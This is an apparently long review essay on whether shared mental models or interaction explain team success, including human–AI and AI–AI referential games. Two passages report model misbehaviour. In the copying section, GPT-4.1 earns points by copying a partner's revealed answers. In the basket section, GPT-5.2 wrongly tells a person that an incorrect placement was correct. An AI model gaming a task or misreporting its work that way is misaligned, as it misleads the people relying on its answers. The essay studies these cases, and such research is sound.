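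Comparing what people and agents know is harder than comparing how they interact. Andrews and colleagues, in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), point out that even with people, researchers obtain only their own model of someone's mental model. They can measure only what they think to ask about, and a question may change the person's mental model. For example, someone asked how fast a car accelerates may conclude that acceleration matters. Researchers can use people's reports of their own thinking, which are not fully reliable, or infer the mental model from behaviour, which also depends on workload, stress and fatigue.

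In a human–AI team, the person and the agent each need a model of the team that includes the other. Andrews and colleagues conclude that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures still hinder putting this idea into practice.

An agent built on a language model can fill in a grid of ratings in seconds, but its ratings may not reflect what guides its actions. The shop's agent might rate "unused account" and "last order" as closely related and still run a query on logins. A researcher could check the ratings against the agent's queries, but would then be measuring knowledge partly through action, so the two measures would no longer be independent.

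People's ratings of their team's shared understanding can be a poor guide to which kind of team will do well. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency-response task. Members of all-human teams rated their shared understanding highest, but their teams scored lowest, and the all-AI teams scored highest. This doesn't refute the claim that shared knowledge helps, because the AI agents may have been better at the task itself, and people can feel that they understand each other without having matching knowledge.

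### Does one produce the other?

Proponents of the activity view could accept every correlation between knowledge and performance and argue that knowledge helps only by improving interaction. A study by Mathieu and colleagues (2000), summarised in UC San Diego's *Shared mental model*, provides some evidence for part of this argument. Members with more similar mental models performed better because their team processes were better.

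The pooled figures suggest that process can't fully explain the link between team knowledge and performance. In the 2017 analysis, team cognition had a correlation of .38 with process, and an earlier meta-analysis had put the correlation between process and performance at .29. If knowledge affected performance only through process, and nothing else connected them, its correlation with performance should be about $0.38 \times 0.29 = 0.11$, but the observed figure was .35. The representation camp can't reduce process to knowledge either. If process predicted performance only because it reflected what members knew, its correlation with performance should be about $0.38 \times 0.35 = 0.13$, rather than the observed .29.

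Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues also found that process and cohesion (how attached members are to the team) together explained 12 per cent of the differences in performance. Adding knowledge (team cognition) raised this to 17 per cent, and knowledge was the strongest of the three predictors.

These correlations are hard to compare fairly, although they appear to favor shared representations. They come from different sets of teams, and "process" combines activities as different as planning and monitoring. A narrower measure of interaction has a stronger correlation with performance. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023) gives a correlation of .42 for information sharing, compared with .35 for team cognition. It lists information sharing under "team knowledge", even though sharing information is an activity. Whether representations or interaction better predict performance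 may therefore depend on which measures are compared and how a reviewer classifies them.

Shared knowledge and interaction also affect each other. People who work together form habits and expectations that guide how they interact next, as happened with "the ice skater" in the tangram study. A researcher who measures shared knowledge and interaction only once will find them correlated but won't be able to tell which came first. The drone experiments are more informative because the researchers intervened. Mixing teams changed how members interacted without changing their measured knowledge, and cross-training increased shared knowledge without producing the most adaptable teams. This suggests that shared knowledge and interaction can vary separately, at least over a few missions.

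Knowledge and interaction may also substitute for each other. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) found that the correlation between team cognition and performance across 107 studies ranged from .22 to .42, depending on the kind of team. The correlation was stronger in teams whose members had different social backgrounds, worked closely with outsiders or lacked a clear line of authority. Niler and colleagues argue that knowledge matters most when a team has little else to support it. Members who share a room can see each other's work and so catch errors caused by mismatched mental models, and a leader can settle disagreements that would otherwise persist.

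If this is right, the value of agreeing on the task depends on how well partners can watch and correct one another. The evidence on distance is modest, because the correlation for geographically dispersed teams was .35, no higher than the average for all teams. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from human teams. But the argument applies readily to an agent that works overnight. A shop owner can tolerate some disagreement with the agent about what "unused" means when approving each deletion, but has to settle the meaning beforehand if the agent will work unsupervised.

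## Can partners succeed without a shared understanding?

Human teammates who score badly on a test of shared mental models still share a great deal, including a language, so research on human teams can't easily show whether partners could succeed without a shared understanding. Simulated agents suit the question better because a researcher can start them with almost nothing in common and then inspect what each has learned. Kondylidis and colleagues did this with agents that had to invent their own signals.

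### A light and a switch

Two agents are in separate rooms. The sender sees a light that is either red or green and sends a signal to the receiver, who opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, but nobody tells the agents which it is. Both gain a point if the receiver takes the right action and lose a point otherwise. The sender never sees the switch and the receiver never sees the light, so they share only the signal and the score.

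The agents take turns as sender and receiver, and each keeps a separate record for each role. As a sender, an agent records how many points each signal has earned for each colour. As a receiver, it records how many points each action has earned in response to each signal. Agents mostly repeat choices that have earned points. They also make random choices, but less and less often, and none after 5,000 episodes.

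After 10,000 episodes, pairs earned full reward and used barely more than two signals. Kondylidis and colleagues also checked whether the receiver had done what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal, which they call meeting the sender's intent. An episode that earns the reward without meeting the sender's intent is a *successful misunderstanding*. On average over 1,000 runs, receivers met the sender's intent in only 49 per cent of episodes. They met it nearly every time in about 40 per cent of runs and almost never in another 40 per cent.

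In the table, partners A and B misunderstand each other in this sense every time. The right actions are to close the switch for red and open it for green.

| Light | A sends | B's response | B sends | A's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | X | closes | Y | closes |
| Green | Y | opens | X | opens |

Every response is right. But A sends X when the light is red and opens the switch when it receives X, which would be the wrong response to a red light. B does the same with Y. If either agent assumed that its partner used the signals as it did, it would wrongly conclude that a red light calls for an open switch. Both would reach the same conclusion, so comparing their conclusions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

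### Why a third agent changes the result

Let $s_A$ be the code that A uses when sending and $r_A$ the code that A uses when reading, and likewise for B. A and B always succeed if

$$s_A = r_B \quad\text{and}\quad s_B = r_A.$$

Nothing here connects $s_A$ with $r_A$, so each direction of communication can settle on its own code. Two colours and two signals allow two codes per direction, or four combinations. All four earn full reward, and in two of them the directions use opposite codes. If the combinations are equally likely, half of all pairs should succeed without sharing a code, which is close to what happened.

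Now suppose there is a third agent, C, and each agent plays with both of the others. B and C must both read A's signals correctly, so $r_B = r_C = s_A$. A and C must both read B's signals correctly, so $r_A = r_C = s_B$. Together, these give $s_A = r_C = r_A$, so A must read signals the same way it sends them. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

In simulated groups that started with three freely mixing agents, receivers met the sender's intent 98 per cent of the time. When a fourth agent joined, the average reward fell to 0.82 over the next 100 episodes, but it recovered to 0.99 out of a possible 1. When a third agent joined an established pair, the average reward settled at only 0.80. That average includes pairs with a single code, which returned to full reward, so pairs with two codes must have done considerably worse than 0.80. If A and B send opposite codes, C can't read both correctly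 until one of them changes a code that has always worked.

Adding agents doesn't help if they can't all play each other. Kondylidis and colleagues ran groups of three in which two agents never played together. These groups also earned nearly full reward while receivers met the sender's intent only half the time, and their average reward was 0.71 after the restriction ended. Four agents divided into two groups, each playing only with the other group, had the same problem. In both setups, every signal crosses from one group to the other, so each direction can again have its own code.

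Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a population needs at least three agents and that each must be able to interact with every other. The second condition seems slightly stronger than the equations require. Five agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours, would also have to use the same code for sending and reading, because following the equations around an odd-numbered ring leads from A's sending code to A's reading code. In a ring of four, the equations lead back to A's sending code, so A's sending and reading codes can differ.

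Studies of more complex agents had found the same separate codes years earlier, so the pattern is not limited to a game with one light and one switch. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave each of two neural networks half of an image and had them agree on which of ten captions described it. They then had agents play with copies of themselves to test whether they understood their own signals. Agents trained in pairs fell to chance, 10 per cent, while agents trained in groups of three or more did as well with themselves as with one another. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) had agents choose the better of two tools for preparing a fruit. The agents chose correctly about 97 per cent of the time with their partners but only 67 per cent with copies of themselves, which was worse than agents that could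 not communicate at all.

The derivation assumes that an agent sends and reads messages the same way with every partner. People don't always do this, because they form conceptual pacts with particular partners. Someone who remembers who they are talking to can use one code with B and another with C, and the two members of each pair can then use different codes, as A and B did. So three people can all work together successfully without meaning the same things by their words.

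### Do A and B really misunderstand each other?

A defender of shared representations could argue that A and B do share an understanding. Danes and Swedes often talk to each other in their own languages, each understanding the other's. *Rolig* means "calm" in Danish and "funny" in Swedish, but a Dane who knows this doesn't misunderstand a Swede who uses the word. Likewise, B interprets X correctly when it comes from A. On this view, A and B share two codes, one for each direction, and the experiment refutes only the claim that partners need a single shared code.

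This objection is right about what each response requires, and "misunderstanding" may be too strong a word. But the Dane knows that there are two meanings and could warn a Norwegian who joined the conversation. A and B interpret X differently and have no record that their codes differ, yet they succeed every time. Each one's responses only had to fit the other's signals, and the activity camp would call that coordination.

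The result also gives some support to the case for shared representations. After 10,000 episodes, pairs with one code and pairs with two had equally perfect records, so an observer could not predict from the records which pairs would fail when a third agent arrived, but could do so by comparing their codes.

The experiment doesn't show that mismatched codes predict failure better than an inability to repair misunderstandings does, because no agent could ask "What do you mean by X?" or watch what its partner did with the switch. The agents had also stopped trying things at random by the time the newcomer joined. People in their position would probably notice the problem and start again with new signals.

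### Partners who match each other and nobody else

Two partners can also have closely matched representations that an outsider would never guess. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) showed two neural networks the same pair of photographs, such as a beaver and a bayonet. One network, the sender, was told which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 symbols to the other, the receiver, which had to choose a photograph. They then measured how similar the two networks' representations were. Pairs that learned to communicate scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, and the few that didn't learn scored 0.39. The representation camp would expect this correlation, but the networks had trained together, and training could have produced both the success and the matching representations.

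But the agents had a similarity of only 0.33 to the network that had processed the photographs for them, which was good at recognising objects. The network had treated two pictures of avocados as alike, but the agents came to treat them as very different, and to treat a cabin in a field and a telephone as almost the same. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the photographs with random noise, agents trained on shared photographs still picked out the right image 95 per cent of the time, so they must have been comparing some low-level property of the two inputs. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) adds that agents can easily win such games this way, since they can turn an image into an arbitrary code, perhaps even from its pixels.

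A person watching the agents succeed with photographs would naturally but wrongly suppose that a certain symbol meant "beaver". A high similarity score between the two agents would not reveal the error. For someone who works with an agent, it matters more that the agent's representations match their own than that they match another agent's.

### Forty-five pairs of GPT-5

Agents built on language models already have a language, so the question is whether they build up an understanding with a particular partner as people do. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of agents running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, play a version of the tangram game and compared them with 42 human pairs. Both partners saw the same board of 20 pieces. One described a target piece for the other to identify, and they swapped roles after each correct answer. The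 agents succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds and people in almost all of them.

The agents also used much the same words as their partners. On its own, this doesn't show that they had agreed on anything, because two strangers describing the same shape will use some of the same words. Wang and colleagues therefore needed to estimate how much wording speakers would share without a shared history. They matched each round in which a pair described a shape with a round in which a different pair described the same shape at about the same stage of its session. Where possible, they also matched the length of the exchange and whether it succeeded. They then treated one speaker from each round as partners. Both members of this artificial pair had experience with the task, but they had never talked to each other. If real partners share more wording than artificial ones, the extra overlap must come from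 what they did together.

The odds that a human speaker used wording they had in common with their partner were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among the agents, 97.9 per cent of turns in real pairs contained shared wording, compared with 98.2 per cent in artificial pairs, so the agents described a shape as they would have described it to any other copy of GPT-5.

This comparison may understate the difference between real and artificial pairs of agents. The agents' turns averaged 59 words, compared with about seven for people. A 59-word description almost always contains some expression that the partner has also used, so real pairs of agents had hardly any room to score higher than artificial ones. The comparison may also somewhat overstate the difference for people, because real human pairs played 78 rounds on average and artificial ones fewer than ten, which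 gave the real pairs more opportunities to repeat each other.

The length of the descriptions is better evidence. When a piece came up for the second time, people cut their description from 29 words to 15, while the agents cut theirs from 72 to 69. The agents also failed more often as a session went on, when their history with a partner should have helped most. But their sessions were short because the game ended as soon as an agent gave away a piece's label, so they described each piece fewer than two times on average. They might have shortened their descriptions somewhat in longer sessions. Training can also encourage shortening. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used examples from human conversations to improve language models' ability to form conventions, though not to the human level.

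Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the same model. Their pairs of GPT-5 agents described ten tangrams five times each. Accuracy rose from 56 per cent in the first block to 99 per cent by the fourth, while the descriptions stayed well over 50 words long. Jones and colleagues argue that if the agents had succeeded only because they already described things alike, they should have done well from the start. The improvement suggests that they developed conventions. Agents were also more likely to keep a description that had worked than one that had failed.

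The two findings can both be true. Jones and colleagues told the agents after every round which figure had been the target, so each agent could learn which descriptions suited which figures. It might have done equally well with any copy of GPT-5 that had had the same practice. Artificial pairs would have helped to distinguish this kind of learning from an agreement between partners, but Jones and colleagues didn't construct any. A direct test would be to swap partners between two experienced pairs halfway through. Accuracy would stay near 99 per cent if the agents had learned only the task, and would fall if they had also learned something about each other.

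Neither study shows that the agents lacked a shared understanding. Both members of each pair were copies of one model and had learned from the same text. In Clark and Marshall's terms, they resemble two psychiatrists who can assume a lot of shared knowledge when they first meet. The partners in the artificial pairs had no history together, but they still had this common background, which may well be why "three-pronged crown" meant the same piece to both. Wang and colleagues have shown that AI agents can succeed without conceptual pacts. Testing whether they could succeed without similar representations would require pairs with different backgrounds. Jones and colleagues found that a person paired with GPT-5 did much worse than two copies of GPT-5.

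### Right answers by copying

Success can also come from a weakness in the task. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that handle both images and text on a game in which each partner has three photographs and must work out which of them the other also has. Each model played 50 games with a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the three, with 15.0 out of 18, compared with 16.6 for people. Its games took about 800 words over 15 turns, while people used 338 words over 74 turns, which gave them many more chances to check a detail or correct a mistake.

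GPT-4.1 earned some of its points by copying answers, regardless of what the photographs showed. One agent would reveal its answers, for example that the first and third photographs were common and the second was not, and its partner would give the same answers for its own three. There are only eight possible sets of answers, so the partners' correct answers sometimes matched, as they did in 56 of the 150 rounds that Imai and colleagues examined. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points more, out of a possible six, in these rounds than in the others, while the difference for people was less than 0.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to reveal answers during the conversation reduced its gap between the two kinds of round to about a quarter of a point.

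Copying works only while the two right answers are the same. The shop owner's first 1,000 accounts were a poor test for a similar reason, because the orders rule and the logins rule picked out the same 40. In both cases, success is weak evidence of shared understanding unless a misunderstanding would have led the partners to give different answers. These models are old, and newer ones may copy less, but a badly designed test could mislead an observer about any model.

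### People who miss the mismatch

The activity camp can reply that partners don't need a shared understanding as long as they notice when something goes wrong. Galantucci and Roberts (2014) tested how well people notice in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, where pairs of students discussed a cartoon by instant message for 15 minutes. Four times during the chat, the software connected each student for 30 seconds to someone from another pair who was discussing a different cartoon. A student might then read about a castle or a celebrity that wasn't in their cartoon. Galantucci and Roberts had described a similar situation to 20 students and professors, all of whom expected people to notice.

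Afterwards, the participants read that half of all conversations had been mixed with another one, and guessed whether theirs was among them. Depending on the task and on which conversations the researchers counted, between 27 and 42 per cent guessed that theirs had not been mixed. The share who noticed nothing may be higher, because in a control group with unmixed conversations, 6 of 20 people said that theirs had been mixed. If people in the main experiment who noticed nothing also guessed this 30 per cent of the time, only about 45 per cent of participants had noticed the mixing. The samples were small, with 34 people in the combined analysis, so these figures are rough.

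People did no better at noticing nonsense face to face. In *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016), a research assistant chatted with 30 people and at some point clearly said, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." When asked a minute later whether they had heard a nonsensical sentence, 20 said no. Only one of the other ten could pick it out of a list. Roberts and colleagues suspect that people let odd remarks pass partly to keep the conversation pleasant.

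Neither study reports how well people did their tasks, so we can't conclude that they did them well despite the confusion. The conversations also had low stakes. Galantucci and Roberts point out that pilots and air traffic controllers, for whom such lapses could be dangerous, follow strict protocols. Still, the results are a problem for the activity camp, which relies on partners to notice and repair trouble, and for Clark's theory, in which partners check that they have understood each other well enough for their purposes.

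Subtler differences should be even easier to miss. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population, based on people's judgements of how similar various things are and what features they have. People tend to believe, wrongly, that others share their variant. Yet they use these nouns with one another every day, presumably because most conversations don't depend on the differences.

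People often catch misunderstandings. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* compares conversations in 12 languages from five continents and finds that listeners in all of them frequently signal that they have not heard or understood something, so the speaker can fix it. But a listener has to sense a problem before asking. In a successful misunderstanding, the words make sense and the result is right, so even an attentive partner has no reason to ask.

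## Do people and AI models fail together because they see things differently?

A person and an AI model can each do a task well with a partner of their own kind but badly with each other. Jones and colleagues found this in the tangram experiment in which pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 99 per cent accuracy. They also had undergraduates play the game with each other and with GPT-5, without telling players which kind of partner they had. As in the games between agents, pairs went through ten figures five times, took turns describing them, and learned the right answer after every choice.

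| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |

If accuracy depended only on each partner's skill, mixed pairs should score between human pairs and GPT-5 pairs. The halfway point is about 69 per cent in the first block and 96 per cent in the last, and mixed pairs fell short of it by about 15 points and 26 points respectively. Both partners could improve, since people improved with people and GPT-5 improved with GPT-5. In mixed pairs, they failed to fit one partner's descriptions to the other's choices, which looks like miscoordination.

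Jones and colleagues suspect that people and GPT-5 interpret the figures differently. They had a smaller model sort the descriptions by type. In human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions relied on an analogy, such as "the ice skater". In pairs of GPT-5 agents, only 5 per cent did, and the rest mostly listed shapes or combined shapes with an analogy. A person who looks for a skater and an agent that looks for a square above two triangles can both describe the figure correctly and still find each other hard to follow. Their concepts would then differ in format, because figures that look alike to one need not look alike to the other.

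The problem could instead be style, since long geometric descriptions may confuse people however GPT-5 interprets the figures. Jones and colleagues therefore wrote a "humanlike" prompt instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description could start as "leaping dancer" plus details of the head, arm and leg, and end as just "leaping dancer". They ran 39 mixed pairs with this prompt, 39 with the original and 32 human pairs.

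With the humanlike prompt, mixed pairs wrote messages no longer than those of human pairs and used analogies about as often. Their accuracy improved slightly but stayed far below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt, however, were both brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues had refined the prompt using games between copies of GPT-5, so this isn't an independent test, but it shows that GPT-5 can play in a human style with a partner like itself.

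### What else could explain the gap?

People might write differently, or try less hard, when they suspect their partner is a machine. They did send longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and with the original prompt 83 per cent guessed it was an AI. With the humanlike prompt, 59 per cent took it for a person, but the gap remained. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of those who took GPT-5 for a person with that of those who didn't.

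GPT-5 might also adapt less to people than to copies of itself. Directors stuck more closely to their pair's previous description of a figure if that description had worked, except when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person. With the humanlike prompt, descriptions that had worked did carry over, but accuracy still didn't reach the human level.

The possibility that GPT-5 sees the figures badly, rather than differently, is harder to dismiss. It may do well with a copy of itself because the copy can match a list of shapes without recognising a dancer. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested six systems that score how well a text fits an image, using people's first descriptions of 12 tangrams. The systems picked the right figure between 15 and 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing and about 77 to 80 per cent for people. These systems can't hold a conversation and are much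 simpler than GPT-5, so their scores show that the task is hard for some machines but not how well GPT-5 does it.

Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found a similar weakness in four open chat models, but it shrank with experience. Without context, the models did only slightly better than chance at telling which tangram a person was describing. Their accuracy rose to about 80 per cent after they read earlier rounds of the same game with the right answers, but only to between 30 and 50 per cent after they read rounds from other people's games. So models can learn a group's private names from examples. It is odd that GPT-5 didn't learn its human partner's names just as well, since it also saw the right answer after every turn. One difference is that the people in the transcripts were settling on names with each other,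 whereas in a mixed pair the human and the model have to settle on names together.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether people and models found the same descriptions hard. With the rounds in their original order, the correlation between people's accuracy and a model's was between .10 and .27, compared with .42 between two groups of people. If the models were just worse at the task, they should have had trouble with the same descriptions as people, but more often, so the low correlations suggest that they interpret the descriptions differently. Bingham's results are mild evidence against this, because there was a weak link between how hard a figure is for people to name and how hard it was for the systems to identify.

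Another test is whether failures depend on who describes the figures. If GPT-5 is just bad at reading people's analogies, mixed pairs should fail mainly when the person describes and GPT-5 chooses. If the partners interpret the figures differently, they should also fail when the roles are reversed.

### Baskets instead of tangrams

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept each partner in one role, so pairs in which a person directed the AI can be compared with pairs in which the AI directed a person. A director described 12 photographs of baskets, one at a time, and a matcher had to put them in the same order, choosing from a set that included a few extra baskets. Partners could send as many messages as they liked. They played four rounds, each with the baskets in a new order. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned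 off. The 89 pairs included 32 human pairs, 18 GPT-5.2 pairs, 22 in which a person directed GPT-5.2 and 17 in which GPT-5.2 directed a person.

In the first round, people who followed GPT-5.2's descriptions placed 85 per cent of the baskets correctly, slightly more than the 80 per cent in human pairs. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy was lower than in any other kind of pair. At first, then, people understood the model's descriptions well enough, but the model had trouble with theirs. A difference in how people and the model see things should cause trouble in both directions, so these results fit better with the model being poor at interpreting descriptions. However, baskets have handles, lids and colours that anyone can name, so they leave less room for interpretation than black silhouettes do.

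Over the next three rounds, human pairs gained about four points a round and ended above 90 per cent. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell from 92 to 77 per cent. Mixed pairs hardly changed when the person directed, but when GPT-5.2 directed they lost about 15 points a round, or about 46 points by the fourth round.

Differing interpretations don't easily explain that collapse, because partners who see baskets differently should do worst at the beginning, before they have had any feedback. Zeng and colleagues found a more mundane cause in the transcripts. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. In one game, a person asked several questions to tell two similar baskets apart and placed the target correctly in the first two rounds. In the third, GPT-5.2 described the wrong basket. In the fourth, it described one that the person had already placed, and when the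 person pointed this out, it replied that the placement was correct. The person couldn't have found the right basket from a description of the wrong one, so the failure was GPT-5.2's own error as director rather than miscoordination.

Order errors probably don't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 also directed in the GPT-5.2 pairs, which lost only about five points a round. When it directed a person, GPT-5.2 also reused less and less of its earlier wording, so someone who had learned one description had to work out another. Some people stopped asking questions after a few unhelpful answers. Human pairs made much better use of their history. One director identified a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which doesn't describe the basket and would work only with that partner.

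### Why did AI pairs improve in one study and decline in the other?

The two experiments differed in almost every respect that could affect learning.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus extras |
| Roles | Alternating | Fixed |
| Messages | One description, then a choice | Free conversation |
| Feedback | After every choice | After each round of 12 |
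| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Images from earlier rounds | Stay in the agent's context | Not shown again |
| AI pairs' accuracy | Rises from 56% to 99% | Falls from 92% to 77% |

Several of these differences favour the tangram pairs. Agents that alternate roles get practice at reading descriptions as well as giving them. With feedback after every choice, an agent learns exactly which description failed. An agent that reasons before it writes is more likely to keep track of which object comes next. The tangram game doesn't even require this tracking, because the screen marks the target.

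Members of both teams later ran a joint experiment to resolve the conflict, reported in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Agents played 40 five-round games with baskets and fixed roles. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played together in half the games, and two copies of the newer GPT-5.5 in the rest. For each model, half the games used a prompt for concise but informative messages, as in the earlier basket study. The other half used a much blunter prompt, based on the humanlike one, that required "just 1-2 words" in later rounds.

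The blunt prompt cut GPT-5.5's conversations by about three quarters, from an average of 710 words a round. Its directors settled on labels such as "bunny red eye", and accuracy in the last round was 97.5 per cent. With the gentler prompt, both models stayed long-winded but were still accurate, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that AI pairs can succeed without forming conceptual pacts. The joint team concluded that prompting explains why the earlier studies disagreed.

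Prompting can explain the disagreement about length but not the one about accuracy, because accuracy was high with both prompts. Baskets and fixed roles aren't enough to make accuracy decline either, since the joint experiment used both. The most likely cause is a difference in the agents' memory. In the joint experiment, they kept an image from every earlier round, marked to show which baskets the matcher had placed correctly. In the earlier basket study, they kept the old messages but not the images, so they had no reliable record of what each description had referred to. Confirming this would require a test that varies only the memory, because the joint experiment also used corrected software and changed how the matcher saw its own progress.

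More reasoning may help too. In follow-ups to the first basket study, Zeng and colleagues tried pairs of GPT-5.2 agents at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 per cent and showed no steady decline. They saw no sign of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily from round to round, but a pair that already places 11 of 12 baskets correctly has little room to improve. They ran each setting at most twice, and one basket changes accuracy in a single game by about eight percentage points, so the runs are too few to show whether reasoning prevents the decline.

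The same follow-ups paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy started at 92 or 83 per cent, depending on which model directed, and ended at 50 per cent either way. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it started at 25 or 33 per cent and ended at 8 or 63 per cent. Again there were at most two runs of each. If the pattern holds in larger samples, pairing people with AI may be hard partly because pairing any two different systems is hard.

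AI pairs have improved quickly. Zhao and Conwell (2025), in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, reported accuracy of only 10 to 30 per cent for pairs of agents built on five earlier models. The figures for mixed pairs could become outdated just as quickly. But the joint experiment included no people, so it can't show whether a person would still do so badly with an AI director.

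Newer evidence covers the opposite direction, in which a person gives instructions and a model follows them. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person says which piece to place. Errors rose from zero when the instructions were more specific than necessary to 77 per cent when they were vague. The models asked for clarification on between 3.5 and 16.7 per cent of turns. They could evidently see the pieces well enough to follow a full description, but they made errors when the instructions left a choice, which they usually made without asking. A person who wasn't allowed to ask would also fail with vague instructions, so these errors needn't reflect an unusual way of seeing.

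### Does practice close the gap?

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to become easier to understand over the course of a game. They began with games between two models, a speaker that described one of four images and a listener that guessed which one. On each turn the speaker produced four descriptions. They found the shortest one the listener had understood and trained the speaker to prefer it to any that was longer or had failed.

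They then tested the speaker on people. Over a game with photographs, its descriptions became 41 per cent shorter while listeners' success rose by 16 per cent. With tangrams, descriptions became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. People also responded faster as the game went on. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but it used much longer messages and did not improve during the game. A speaker trained only for brevity gave short, useless descriptions, and a listener model using them to identify photographs did little better than chance.

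Practice between models might not have helped people, because neural networks that train together can develop a code that they can use with each other but outsiders can't understand. This speaker didn't develop such a code, probably because it started from a model that had already learned human language.

With tangrams, the model also needed help before it could practise. At first it couldn't produce distinct descriptions for different figures, so Vaduguru and colleagues trained its image-processing component on descriptions that people had written. In effect, this brought the model's representation of tangrams closer to the human one before practice began. The representation camp could credit the training and the activity camp the practice, but nobody can say how much each contributed without a comparison that leaves out the training.

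The experiment also tested the model only as the describer, with a person choosing, whereas GPT-5.2 had the most trouble in the first round when it had to follow a person's descriptions. The scores aren't comparable with those from the tangram experiment with GPT-5, because a random guess among four images is right a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth in that experiment. Vaduguru and colleagues also had people act as speakers, and classed 9 of 30 with photographs and 6 of 12 with tangrams as inconsistent because they kept changing their wording late in the game. Even a model that learned perfectly from experience would struggle with a partner like that.

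### Measuring how alike two systems are

None of these experiments measured whether people and models represent the images in the same way. Jones and colleagues inferred from failure that the representations differ, which is about as risky as inferring from success that they are shared. Researchers can measure the similarity between two neural networks' representations more directly, and a popular score for this is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019.

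To calculate it, researchers give both networks the same inputs. They record the first network's internal responses in a matrix $X$, with one row for each input and one column for each unit, and the second network's responses in a matrix $Y$. They then centre each column by subtracting its average. The simplest version of the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

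where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when inputs that resemble each other in one network also resemble each other in the other. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The networks can have different numbers of units, because the score compares relations among inputs.

Suppose four single-unit networks process the same four tangrams, two standing figures followed by two sitting ones. The last column compares each network with network A.

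| Network | Responses | What it distinguishes | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, −1, −1 | Standing from sitting | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, −2, −2 | The same, more strongly | $8^2/(4\times16)=1$ |
| C | 3, 1, −1, −3 | Standing from sitting, and figures within each group | $8^2/(4\times20)=0.8$ |
| D | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Facing left from facing right | $0^2/(4\times4)=0$ |

A and D could each describe the figures truthfully and still not help each other, and Jones and colleagues suspect that people and GPT-5 have this problem. But a low CKA score doesn't always indicate such a problem, because stretching a network's internal responses unevenly can lower CKA without changing the network's answers, as in the networks Braun and colleagues studied.

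### Do similar models work better together?

In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 open language models with each other and with themselves, for a total of 276 pairs. They fed both models in each pair the same texts, used CKA to measure how similar the representations in every layer of one were to those in every layer of the other, and averaged the results. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.92. The least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, so models in the same family don't necessarily have similar representations.

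One of their games resembles the tangram task. A model chose a secret word beginning with a given letter and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. The most similar pairs made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. This supports the representation camp's prediction, at least for models that get a single hint and cannot ask about it.

More similar pairs of models also earned more in games about money, but these results concern cooperation at least as much as coordination. In one game, each player could put money into a shared pot, which grew by 30 per cent and was then split equally between the two. A player got back only 65 cents of each dollar it put in, so it could earn more by contributing nothing. The pair's success therefore depended on the models' willingness to contribute as well as their ability to anticipate each other.

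Potter and colleagues tested whether similar models do well only because they make similar choices, using the three games that involved choosing numbers. In two, representational similarity still predicted the result after they controlled for the difference between the players' choices, but the difference in choices did not predict it. In the third, each player tried to guess two thirds of the average of both guesses, and the pattern reversed. That game has a single stable solution, both players choosing zero, so partners who can work it out need little else in common.

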